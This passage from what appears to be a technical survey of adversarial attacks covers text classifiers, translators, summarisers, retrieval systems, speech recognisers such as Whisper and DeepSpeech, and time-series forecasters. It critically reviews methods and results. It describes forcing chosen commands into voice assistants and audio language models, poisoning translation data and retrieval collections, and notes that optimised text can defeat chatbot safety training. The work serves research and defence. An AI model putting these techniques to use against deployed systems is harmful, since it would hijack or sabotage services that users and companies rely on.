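In the toy example, 90% "good" and 10% "dull" gives (0.8, 0.02). The probabilities can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. A model might react to a mixture in a way that it would not react to any real word, so the attack adds random noise $g$ and a temperature $T$ when it computes the probabilities from the adjustable scores $\Theta$:

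$$\pi_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,u}+g_{i,u})/T\big)}.$$

When $T$ is low, each draw is close to a single word. This is known as the Gumbel-softmax method.

The attacker minimises a loss with three parts: the attack loss, a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable, and a penalty for changing the original meaning. The last penalty uses BERTScore, which compares two texts using the vectors a language model computes for each word in context. The attacker then samples actual texts from the optimised probabilities until one fools the model.

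The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a Transformer, on news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%. An earlier attack, which searched for word replacements by querying the model, had cut it to 10.6%. On film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of GPT-2 from 93.8% to 7.6%, and the altered reviews had an average similarity of 0.98 to the originals. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, similarity fell as low as 0.74 for one model. The attack's penalties discourage large changes but set no fixed limit on edits, so its success rates are hard to compare with HotFlip's.

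### Choosing a goal when the output is a sentence

All of these attacks target classifiers. Changing one "the" to "a" in a translation or summary would do no harm, so *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) sets two more demanding goals for attacks on sequence-to-sequence models such as translators and summarisers.

The first is an output that shares no word with the original. Let $s_1,\dots,s_M$ be the original output and $z_t^{(y)}$ the model's score for word $y$ at position $t$. The attacker minimises

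$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y\neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}.$$

Each term is positive while the original word has the highest score at its position. Once another word leads by the margin $\kappa$, the term stops falling and the optimiser can reduce the terms for other positions.

The second goal is an output that contains chosen keywords $k_1,\dots,k_K$, in any position:

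$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\; \min_{t}\; \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{y\neq k_i} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k_i)}\Big\}.$$

For each keyword, the minimum over $t$ picks the position where that keyword is closest to being the model's top prediction. Two keywords could be matched to the same position, so the attack excludes any position that a keyword already occupies.

Cheng and colleagues first tried optimising the embeddings freely and rounding to the nearest words at the end, but all 100 attempts to make chosen keywords appear in the output failed. Their final method rounds to real words at every step and penalises distance from the nearest word. It also penalises the sum $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2$ of the lengths of the changes, which tends to leave most words exactly as they were, whereas the usual squared penalty would change nearly all of them slightly.

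They tested the method on LSTM models, including a summariser that writes headlines for news sentences averaging 30.1 words and an English–German translator given captions averaging 11.5 words.

| Goal | Summarisation: success | Summarisation: words changed | Translation: success | Translation: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
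| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

An attack can meet the no-overlap goal even if the new output shares words with the original, because the loss and the success count both compare outputs position by position. One attack counted as a success changed the output from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which also contains "a", "the" and "world", but in different positions.

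The edits are also large for such short texts. Planting three keywords in a translation changed nearly half the words of the average caption. As evidence that the meaning survived, Cheng and colleagues report that a sentiment analyser classified only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences differently from the originals. This is a weak test for news, since a sentence can become nonsense without becoming more positive or negative. One altered sentence began "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", where the original had "North Korea is entering".

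### Are these models harder to fool than image classifiers?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers. They argue that people notice changed words more easily than changed pixels, and that forcing a model to output one exact sentence out of almost infinitely many is harder than forcing it to output one label out of a thousand.

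Both points are plausible, but the experiments do not compare the two kinds of model. Cheng and colleagues attacked no image classifier, and two changed words cannot be converted into a pixel budget. Discrete input can't be the whole explanation, since text classifiers have it too and the attacks above often fool them. A large set of possible outputs makes it harder to force one exact sentence, but it also gives the model many more ways to be wrong. Cheng and colleagues report that attacks meant only to change the output succeed every time. The claim is reasonable when an attacker wants a specific complete sentence and can change only a few words, but it lacks evidence as a general ranking.

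In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) compared how much each attack on Transformer translation models changed the source text with how much it changed the translation, and found the two roughly proportional. On BLEU, which measures shared runs of words, the translations lost 0.08 to 0.20 more similarity than the sources did. On two measures meant to capture meaning, the difference was between −0.01 and 0.06.

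The most effective attack was also the crudest. It shuffled the letters within each word, turning "Cars get many more miles" into "arCs egt myna emro ielsm", and the translator copied most of the garbled words into its Russian output. The tested attacks were inefficient, but the history of broken image defences suggests that better ones may exist.

### When a changed translation is not an error

If an attacker replaces "adversarial" with "friendly" in "he's very adversarial", a good translator should produce a different translation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use this example to argue that many published attacks prove less than they seem to. The objection applies to Seq2Sick's keywords, since "police arrest" is arguably a reasonable summary of a text about detectives who apprehended something.

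Michel and colleagues propose scoring both sides. Let $x$ be the source, $\hat{x}$ the altered source, $y$ a human reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the model's translations of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The damage to the translation is its relative loss of similarity to the reference, or zero if it did not get worse:

$$d_{\mathrm{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s(y,y_M)}\right).$$

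The attack succeeds if

$$s(x,\hat{x}) + d_{\mathrm{tgt}} > 1,$$

which means that it damaged the translation more than it damaged the source. In one French example, three typos left a source similarity of 0.81 and cost the translation 84% of its score, for a total of 1.65. Another attack damaged the source more, leaving a similarity of 0.54, and did not lower the translation's score at all. Its total of 0.54 counts as a failure.

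For the similarity $s$, they recommend chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two texts share. Its correlation with human ratings of French sentence pairs was 0.59, better than BLEU's 0.42 but still moderate. On pairs that differ only by swapped letters, the correlation was 0.38. Inserting "not" into a sentence would also hardly change a character-based score.

*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) addresses that problem for translation by language models that look up extra information. It combines an edit rate and an embedding similarity with a contradiction rate, which measures how often one text contradicts the other. This combination is still imperfect. When a model was asked to write the opposite of a given meaning, the contradiction rate was 87% for Russian-to-English but only 63% for Finnish-to-English.

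Another approach is to change the input in a way whose correct effect on the output is known. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019), a Transformer correctly translated a Chinese sentence as "he is a handicapped person, my daughter is in good health". Replacing "he" with "she" in the Chinese turned the first half into "one of her handicapped people". The replacement changed the meaning of the source, but only the pronoun should have changed in the translation.

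### Recurrent and Transformer translators under the same attack

Michel and colleagues ran the same attacks on LSTM and Transformer translators, changing up to three words in sentences being translated from French, German and Czech into English. The attacker could use any replacement, one of the original word's ten nearest neighbours in embedding space, or the original word with its inner letters swapped. The table averages their results over the three languages, on a scale of 0 to 100. An attack succeeds when source similarity and translation damage add up to more than 100.

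| Model vocabulary | Replacement | LSTM: source similarity | LSTM: translation damage | Transformer: source similarity | Transformer: translation damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Any word | 72.3 | 25.5 | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| Words | Nearest neighbour | 77.9 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 19.8 |
| Words | Swapped letters | 84.6 | 24.2 | 85.7 | 22.2 |
| Word pieces | Any piece | 71.7 | 26.3 | 70.9 | 24.8 |
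| Word pieces | Nearest neighbour | 77.3 | 16.1 | 75.2 | 18.7 |
| Word pieces | Swapped letters | 87.1 | 19.2 | 87.0 | 17.7 |

Only swapped letters consistently succeed. A word-based model treats a misspelt word as unknown, so the attack is close to deleting the word. LSTMs lose slightly more than Transformers to swapped letters, but Transformers lose more to nearest-neighbour swaps. Michel and colleagues take the latter result as a sign that Transformers are less robust to small changes in the embeddings. But the nearest-neighbour swaps also altered the Transformers' source sentences more, and with word pieces the combined scores differ by only about half a point. The two models did not receive identical swaps either, since each has its own embeddings and neighbours.

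By contrast, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, found Transformers more robust than recurrent models in sentiment analysis, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Cheng and colleagues also report that Seq2Sick's one-keyword attack succeeded 17% less often on a Transformer than on LSTMs, although the Transformer used word pieces and the LSTMs used whole words.

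The ranking is reversed when the attacker plants malicious training data instead of changing the input. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020), the Transformer learned malicious translations most readily and the LSTM least, perhaps because a model that translates better also learns bad examples better. These results do not show that either architecture is safer in general, and the differences between architectures under Michel and colleagues' attacks are small compared with the differences between types of edit.

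### Attacks on current translators

Recent work often looks for sentences that are hard to translate, without trying to preserve the original meaning. Its main purpose is to build harder tests, because good translation models now score almost equally well on the standard ones.

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, rank word swaps with gradients, as HotFlip does, but the gradients come from a model that predicts how badly a text will be translated. Their search first makes the text hard to translate, then makes it fluent by lowering its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. In one run, the search turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into gibberish and then into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

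The average score from an automatic quality estimator fell from 0.93 to 0.82 across three translators and five languages. The score for Google's Gemini-3-Flash fell by 0.11, almost as much as the 0.13 drop for the oldest and weakest translator. The estimator compares each translation with the altered sentence, not the original. This avoids Michel and colleagues' objection, because a bad translation of the altered sentence is an error whatever the original meant. But the altered sentence is then more a new test sentence than a slightly altered input.

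Human ratings were less favourable. On a five-point scale, translation quality fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals, while the grammar of the English fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Average perplexity had not risen, so the optimiser had met the fluency measure without producing fluent text. Some translation errors are still clear, including one case where the translator left out a sentence that it had translated correctly before the edit.

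Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite sentences, rewarding it when an automatic judge gave their translations lower scores. The judge's average score fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on the texts used in training and from 0.74 to 0.54 on an earlier test set. Because training optimised this score, the human ratings are better evidence. Native German speakers rated the German translations 41.3 out of 100, down from 56.5, although training had used only Italian translations. Ratings of the English text fell less, by 2.6 points for grammar and 7.1 for naturalness.

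The reward requires only a loose similarity to the original, because a stricter requirement led the model to make minimal edits. In one rewrite, "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" became "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which changed the meaning from selling to ordinary people to mixing with them. With too much training, the model ended up repeating a few effective phrases, such as ones built on "high" and "high stakes".

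### Summaries and search results

Some edits are invisible to readers. In an example from *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), replacing one letter of "silicon" with a Cyrillic look-alike made a summariser leave out the article's opening sentence, which reported a 40% gain in efficiency. The rest of the summary was coherent, so a reader would have no reason to suspect an omission. The edit meets Michel and colleagues' standard better than most word swaps, but one example gives no success rate, and a filter that standardises characters should stop it. In an example from *AdvSumm* (2025), changing a person's name made a summary biased and unfaithful.

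HotFlip also works against search systems that represent queries and documents as vectors and return the closest matches. The attacker writes new passages and plants them in the collection, so there is no original meaning to preserve, and the natural limit to set on the attack is the number of planted passages. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) cut the time to create a passage from four hours to 15 minutes. The attack was weaker against newer retrievers and did poorly when the attacker lacked access to the target model. When passages were meant to be returned for any query, success depended on how many the attacker planted.

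Optimised text can also defeat the safety training of chatbots, as the earlier research that Kalikman and colleagues review shows.

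## Forcing a chosen transcript from a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser turns sound into text. Digital sound is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, so an attacker can change it as smoothly as a picture and, unlike with text input, never has to round the result to a real word. The attacker usually wants the recogniser to output a particular sentence, such as a command to a voice assistant, so merely causing a misspelling achieves little.

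A recording does not show which moment of sound produced which letter. The letters of "open the door" could fall at many points in a clip, so the attacker has no fixed set of labels to aim at.

### Summing over every possible timing

Many recognisers handle the timing with connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. The network cuts the recording into short frames and gives each frame a probability for every letter, for the space, and for a blank symbol, written here as a hyphen. To read off the text, one merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "aab--b" becomes "abb". A frame-by-frame spelling that reduces to the phrase $p$ is an alignment of $p$. The probability of the phrase is the sum over all its alignments:

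$$\Pr(p\,|\,x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \;\prod_{i} y^{i}_{\pi_i},$$

where $y^i_c$ is the probability of symbol $c$ in frame $i$ and $\Pi(p)$ is the set of alignments.

Take the phrase "ab" and three frames. Suppose the probabilities of a, b and the blank are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first frame, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the second, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the third. Five alignments reduce to "ab":

| Alignment | Probability |
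|---|---|
| aab | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 |
| abb | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 |
| a-b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144 |
| -ab | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054 |
| ab- | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054 |

The total is 0.468, and the CTC loss is its negative logarithm, 0.76. For real recordings, dynamic programming computes the sum without listing the alignments. An attacker who minimises this loss for a target phrase does not have to choose its timing, because the gradient gives the most weight to the alignments that are already most likely.

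### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this loss against Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which converts sound into 50 frames of frequency features per second and passes them through an LSTM. The best earlier targeted attack could only reach phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner solved

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau,$$

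where $t$ is the target phrase and $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ compares the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording, in decibels. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit $\tau$ and continued until they could find no solution.

The attack was tested on 100 clips with ten wrong transcripts each, and it produced the exact target every time. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning the added noise peaked at about 1/35 of the speech's peak amplitude. The paper compares this to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. In 95% of cases, the distortion was between −15 and −45 dB. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

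Minimising CTC loss can make unnecessary changes to the audio. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already returns "ABCX", it still makes the A more A-like. Carlini and Wagner therefore held the first attack's alignment fixed and gave each frame a loss that, like Seq2Sick's, stops falling once the right symbol scores highest. They also weighted each frame separately, since some letters are harder to force. Mean distortion fell to −38 dB, but the attack was reliable only against greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest symbol in each frame. Beam search, which weighs several alignments, often returned a transcript close to the target but not identical.

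Silence was the easiest target, needing a perturbation below −45 dB. Forcing 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output, took a perturbation of −18 dB, and making classical music transcribe as speech took −20 dB.

The fast gradient sign method could cause errors but not force a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss along two straight lines from a clean recording. The loss fell faster at first in the fast gradient direction but then levelled off, while towards a known adversarial example it kept falling until the transcript matched the target. They attribute the levelling off to the frequency transform and the many LSTM steps. The perturbation changes the LSTM's hidden states, so a gradient measured on the clean recording soon becomes outdated. The need to produce a specific phrase probably matters too, since a single step was enough to cause unspecified errors.

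A little random noise destroyed these perturbations. Making them survive the noise required about 10 dB more distortion, and making them survive MP3 compression required about 15 dB more.

### Hiding the perturbation from human hearing

A limit on the largest change, as used for images, works poorly for sound. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, notes that audio with a small $\ell_2$ change can still be jarring. People have trouble hearing quiet sounds close in frequency to a louder one. This effect is called masking, and MP3 encoders use it to decide what to discard. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the hearing thresholds that result from masking to hide commands from listeners while attacking a recogniser that combined a neural network with an older statistical model.

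Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, did the same to Lingvo, an LSTM recogniser with attention. They split the recording into short windows, compute the masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency band $k$, and add a penalty for each band where the perturbation's level $\bar p_\delta(k)$ exceeds it:

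$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor} \max\big\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big\},$$

where $N$ is the window length in samples. If the threshold in a band is 35 dB, a perturbation of 30 dB costs nothing there and one of 40 dB costs 5. Minimising this penalty from the start failed, so they first found a small perturbation that forced the target and then moved its energy below the threshold, with no limit on its peak. The attack forced full sentences every time, and a listening study supported the claim that people could hardly hear it.

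### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all change a sound before it reaches the recogniser. Qin and colleagues simulated the echoes of many rooms and minimised the average loss over them:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(f((x+\delta) * r),\,t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon,$$

where $r$ describes one room's echoes and $*$ applies them to the sound. Their examples worked only in simulation. *Imperio* (2019) reported success with real playback across different rooms, even when the microphone picked up only a reflection. Its target was again a partly statistical recogniser.

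Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tried to make a hidden attack that also works when played aloud. The attack targeted Wav2Vec2, a Transformer recogniser trained with CTC, and used more than 700 simulated rooms at once. Without the masking penalty, none of ten playbacks gave the exact target phrase, and the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the target phrase) was 44%. With a small masking penalty, four of ten playbacks succeeded and the error rate fell to 9%. Without room simulation, none succeeded.

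Protopopov was surprised that hiding the perturbation also made it more effective. A simpler explanation is that the hidden version was optimised for 11.5 hours and the other version for one hour. The test used one loudspeaker and one laptop, and listeners still heard the result as noise. The number of steps grew exponentially as the hiding requirement became stricter, so Protopopov stopped at 15% of the planned penalty.

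An attacker targeting live speech doesn't know what the speaker will say next. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, use a language model to predict the next words and shape a three-second perturbation based on the prediction. The attack didn't aim for a chosen transcript, but it raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from 2% to 35.6%. They report that it beat PGD, even though PGD had the whole recording. An attacker with the whole recording can do everything a live attacker can, so their PGD baseline was probably weak.

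### Recognisers that build on their own output

Whisper, a public recogniser from OpenAI, uses an encoder to turn the sound into vectors and an autoregressive decoder to write the transcript from them. The decoder uses attention to find the relevant part of the recording for each token. Because Whisper does not label each frame, the attacker can use ordinary cross-entropy on the target tokens, with no sum over alignments.

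The new difficulty lies at the start. When Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ran Carlini and Wagner's method on Whisper, the first token was especially hard to change. They counted it twice ($\lambda=1$):

$$L = \frac{1}{L_t+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,\ell_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{L_t}\ell_i\Big],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy for token $i$ and $L_t$ is the length of the target. The standard loss can hide this failure because it computes each $\ell_i$ as if all the earlier target tokens were already in place. Suppose a ten-token target has a first token with probability 0.1 and nine others with probability 0.99. The average loss is only 0.24, yet in a real run the decoder will probably start with a different word and never reach the other nine.

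Olivier and Raj measured perturbations by signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the perturbation. At 40 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the speech's overall amplitude. The table gives results for the multilingual models. Any transcription error counts in the untargeted column, while the targeted attack had to produce exactly "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

| Whisper model | Word error, clean | Word error, random noise at 0 dB | Word error, untargeted PGD at 40 dB | Targeted success | Mean ratio, targeted |
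|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

For every model, PGD did slightly more damage than random noise of a hundred times the amplitude. Whisper's very large training set made it resistant to random noise, but Whisper-small did about as badly under PGD as a similarly sized Transformer trained on far less data.

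The targeted results come from 17 recordings, so 82.4% means 14 successes and 52.9% means nine. Olivier and Raj say that they counted only successes above 30 dB, which is hard to reconcile with the averages for the two largest models. The larger multilingual models needed louder perturbations, but size did not clearly protect them.

Because each step depends on the earlier ones, an attacker can cause many errors by changing a single early decision. Whisper identifies the language with an ordinary classification step before it transcribes. Thirty PGD steps at 45 dB made the medium model choose the wrong language, and its word error rate on Armenian and Lithuanian passed 100%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. A single perturbation trained on 70 sentences also raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points on new recordings in all the languages.

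An attacker can reuse such a universal perturbation across recordings instead of building a new one for each (Shen, 2025, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*). *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second sound that, played before any speech, makes the decoder stop at once and return nothing. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) uses a universal perturbation to make Whisper translate when the user asked it to transcribe.

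Large language models that accept audio have a similar weak point in their encoder. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) trains one perturbation for each command, such as "Unlock the door". Average success on unfamiliar datasets ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%, depending on the command, while random noise never succeeded. Like the latent attack on VAEs, the method needs the encoder but not the rest of the model.

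### Why chosen transcripts rarely transfer

Most of these attacks need the model's weights, which companies keep private for commercial voice assistants. *SoK* tested whether an attacker could use a copy of the model instead. It trained nine DeepSpeech models that differed only in their random seed, and nine more with the same seed. None of 17,243 examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the target phrase on another copy, and the phrase was never among that copy's ten most likely transcripts. None of 239,968 PGD examples transferred either.

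Attacks did transfer when the target was close to the original transcript. When the attacker aimed at the model's second choice, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", 6.5% of quiet examples and 40% of loud ones transferred. *SoK* attributes the failures to randomness in graphics-processor arithmetic, which makes even copies trained with the same seed differ. This does not explain why the differences matter so much more than in image classifiers, where attacks transfer between separately trained models.

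In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues studied why adversarial examples rarely transfer between speech recognisers by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. Transfer stayed at 0% whenever they changed the full DeepSpeech, so they switched to a tiny recogniser of nine spoken digits and trained five copies of each version.

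| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| Learned layers in place of fixed frequency features | 60% |
| One label per clip in place of one letter per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences | 4% |

Recurrence hinders transfer, but the form of the output matters at least as much. If each of 30 letters transferred independently with probability 0.9, the whole phrase would transfer only 4% of the time. Transfer fell to 19% when the same recogniser was trained on pictures of digits, so sound itself does not seem to be the obstacle.

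Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested how the target affects whether an attack transfers to another model. On CIFAR-10, attacks that forced only the top label transferred more than 30% of the time, but transfer fell to about 10%, the level of chance, as the attacks also forced the second label, the third and so on. In speech, an attack that only added "But" to the start of a transcript transferred 18% of the time. They argue that an attack with a demanding target relies on many of the small patterns a model has learned, so it transfers only if the other model has learned the same ones.

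They also found an exception among models such as Wav2Vec2, which first learn to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. This pretraining may lead them to learn many of the same patterns. They built perturbations at 30 dB using two such models, and used a third to decide when to stop. Targeted success was 50% to 81% on six other models pretrained on similar data, about 20% on two pretrained on different data, and 6% to 8% on four without this kind of pretraining. These percentages measure how many words of the target came out right, so 50% does not mean that half the commands worked perfectly.

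The attack settings also affect transfer. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the failed examples in *SoK* were too closely fitted to one model. Olivier and colleagues' results partly support this. Transfer between pretrained models collapsed when they switched off dropout (the random disabling of units) during the attack, but dropout did not help against models trained from scratch. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) optimises examples on several different recognisers together and reports 100% success against commercial systems without querying them, compared with about 30% and 50% for two earlier methods.

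### Transfer between large models since 2025

Recent work on large models mostly confirms that transfer across architectures is weak. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks models that combine sound, pictures and text. Its perturbations cut the similarity between clean and altered encodings to 0.50 on the encoder they were built for, but only to 0.62–0.75 on three others. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that inaudible attacks on speech-cleaning models did not transfer even between three versions of the same model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that most ordinary attacks built on Whisper-small had little effect on CTC recognisers.

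Some newer attacks alter the meaning or voice features of speech and try to cause any error rather than a chosen transcript. In an example from *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), an attack made Whisper Large transcribe a ten-word sentence about a walk in the park as 24 words, ending with "have fun watching people?" repeated three times. Random noise only changed "roaming" to "blooming".

The clearest danger is to companies that adapt a public model and keep the result private. *SoK* suggested in 2020 that attacks might transfer between a model and its fine-tuned copy. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested this with four public models, including two versions of Whisper, and copies fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations built only on the public models, at 27 dB or quieter, raised the fine-tuned copies' average word error rate from 16.4%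 to 92.6%. Copies fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of data were still vulnerable. They tested only untargeted attacks, so their results show that an attacker could make such a private recogniser useless, but not that an attacker could choose its transcript.

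## Attacks on forecasts drawn by random sampling

Many forecasting models have no single output for an attacker to target, unlike speech recognition models, where an attack targets one transcript. Suppose an electricity company wants to forecast demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow and estimate the uncertainty. Its autoregressive model draws the next hour's demand from a probability distribution, feeds that value back in, and repeats until it reaches 6 p.m. Each run gives a different possible future. The forecast is the average of many runs or another summary, such as the share of runs in which demand exceeds a limit.

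The attacker therefore has to move an average. Let $x$ be the past values, $y$ a sampled future, $q(y|x)$ the model's distribution over futures and $\chi(y)$ the summary of interest. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, look for the perturbation that brings the average closest to a target $t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot|x+\delta)}[\chi(y)],\; t\Big),$$

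where $\phi$ is a distance. Beyond one step there is usually no formula for this average, because every drawn value passes through the network again, so users estimate it from samples. The attacker needs its gradient, and drawing a random number is not an operation with an obvious derivative. If one run gives a demand of 103, it is unclear how much that 103 depends on the input, since the next run would have given another number anyway.

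### Two ways to differentiate an average over samples

The **score-function estimator** differentiates the probabilities and leaves the samples alone. Writing the average as an integral and using $\nabla q = q\,\nabla\log q$ gives

$$\nabla_\delta \int \chi(y)\,q(y|x+\delta)\,dy = \int \chi(y)\,q\,\nabla_\delta\log q\;dy = \mathbb{E}\big[\chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta \log q(y|x+\delta)\big].$$

The attacker draws some futures, multiplies each one's summary by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the products.

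The **reparametrisation estimator** separates the randomness from the input. It writes a Gaussian draw as $\mu+\sigma\eta$, as a VAE does when it picks a code, so that the noise $\eta$ does not depend on the input. An attacker who draws all the $\eta$ values first and holds them fixed can treat the future as an ordinary function $y=g(\delta,\eta)$, so that

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}[\chi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\nabla_\delta\,\chi(g(\delta,\eta))\big].$$

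In an LSTM forecaster, each step computes $y_i=\mu(h_i)+\sigma(h_i)\,\eta_i$ and feeds $y_i into the next hidden state. Once the noise terms $\eta_i$ are fixed, the attacker can unroll the network and backpropagate as usual, including through the model's own sampled outputs.

A one-step example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the forecast has mean $100+\delta$ and standard deviation 5, and the summary is $y$ itself, so the true gradient is 1. With reparametrisation, $y=100+\delta+5\eta$, and the derivative is exactly 1 for every sample. With the score function, the gradient of the log-probability at $\delta=0$ is $(y-100)/25=\eta/5$, so each sample contributes

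$$(100+5\eta)\cdot\frac{\eta}{5} = 20\eta+\eta^2.$$

This also averages 1, but its variance is 402, a standard deviation of about 20. With 50 samples, the number Dang-Nhu and colleagues use, the estimate is typically off by 2.8 and has the wrong sign more than a third of the time. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 40,000 samples.

Most of that noise comes from the term $20\eta$, which reflects only the size of the forecast. Subtracting 100 from the summary removes the term without changing the average, and the error with 50 samples falls to 0.2. Dang-Nhu and colleagues use the score function without such a correction. The omission probably matters little for share returns, which are already close to zero, but it may exaggerate the advantage of reparametrisation for electricity demand.

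Reparametrisation also fails for some summaries of the forecast, such as the probability that a share reaches a set price within ten days. Each sampled future either reaches that price or does not, and a tiny change to the input almost never changes the outcome for any of them, so the estimated gradient is zero even though the probability has changed. The attacker can instead use the score function or replace the yes-or-no outcome with a smooth approximation. Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested only attacks that used smooth summaries.

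### Share prices and electricity demand

Their first victim was an LSTM that reads 241 daily prices of a share in the S&P 500 index and samples the next ten. The summary is the return after $h$ days, $y_h/x_{\mathrm{last}}-1$. The share counts as a "buy" if the 95% confidence interval for the expected return lies above a threshold, a "sell" if it lies below, and "uncertain" otherwise. The attacker tries to turn every other label into "sell", and then every other label into "buy". The budget uses relative changes, since a share price means little without its scale:

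$$\|\delta\|_x = \Big(\sum_i (\delta_i/x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

At $\epsilon=0.1$ the attacker can change one price by 10% or all 241 by 0.64% each. With this budget, attacks using reparametrisation succeeded in 16% more cases than attacks using the score function.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attacked forecasts that depend on a condition, such as the expected price in five days if the price in ten days takes a given value. The model draws futures as usual and gives more weight to those that fit the condition. Reparametrisation works easily with these weights, and attacks using it succeeded about 80% of the time at $\epsilon=0.1$, about as often as without a condition. The score function would need another round of sampling for each future, so they did not try it.

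A second test attacked a trading strategy that buys the shares with the highest predicted returns and sells those with the lowest. A perturbation budget of 0.016, equivalent to changing one price by 1.6%, was enough to cause a loss. However, the strategy's profit was small even before the attack, at just under 1% over ten days when trading ten shares each way.

These tests model a trader who moves prices by buying and selling. The optimiser fits the perturbation using later prices that the trader would not see until almost a year after making the earliest trades. Any attacker on a live stream likewise has to act before seeing later data. The tests also leave the true later prices unchanged, although real trades would move them. An attacker who can tamper with the data feed is more plausible.

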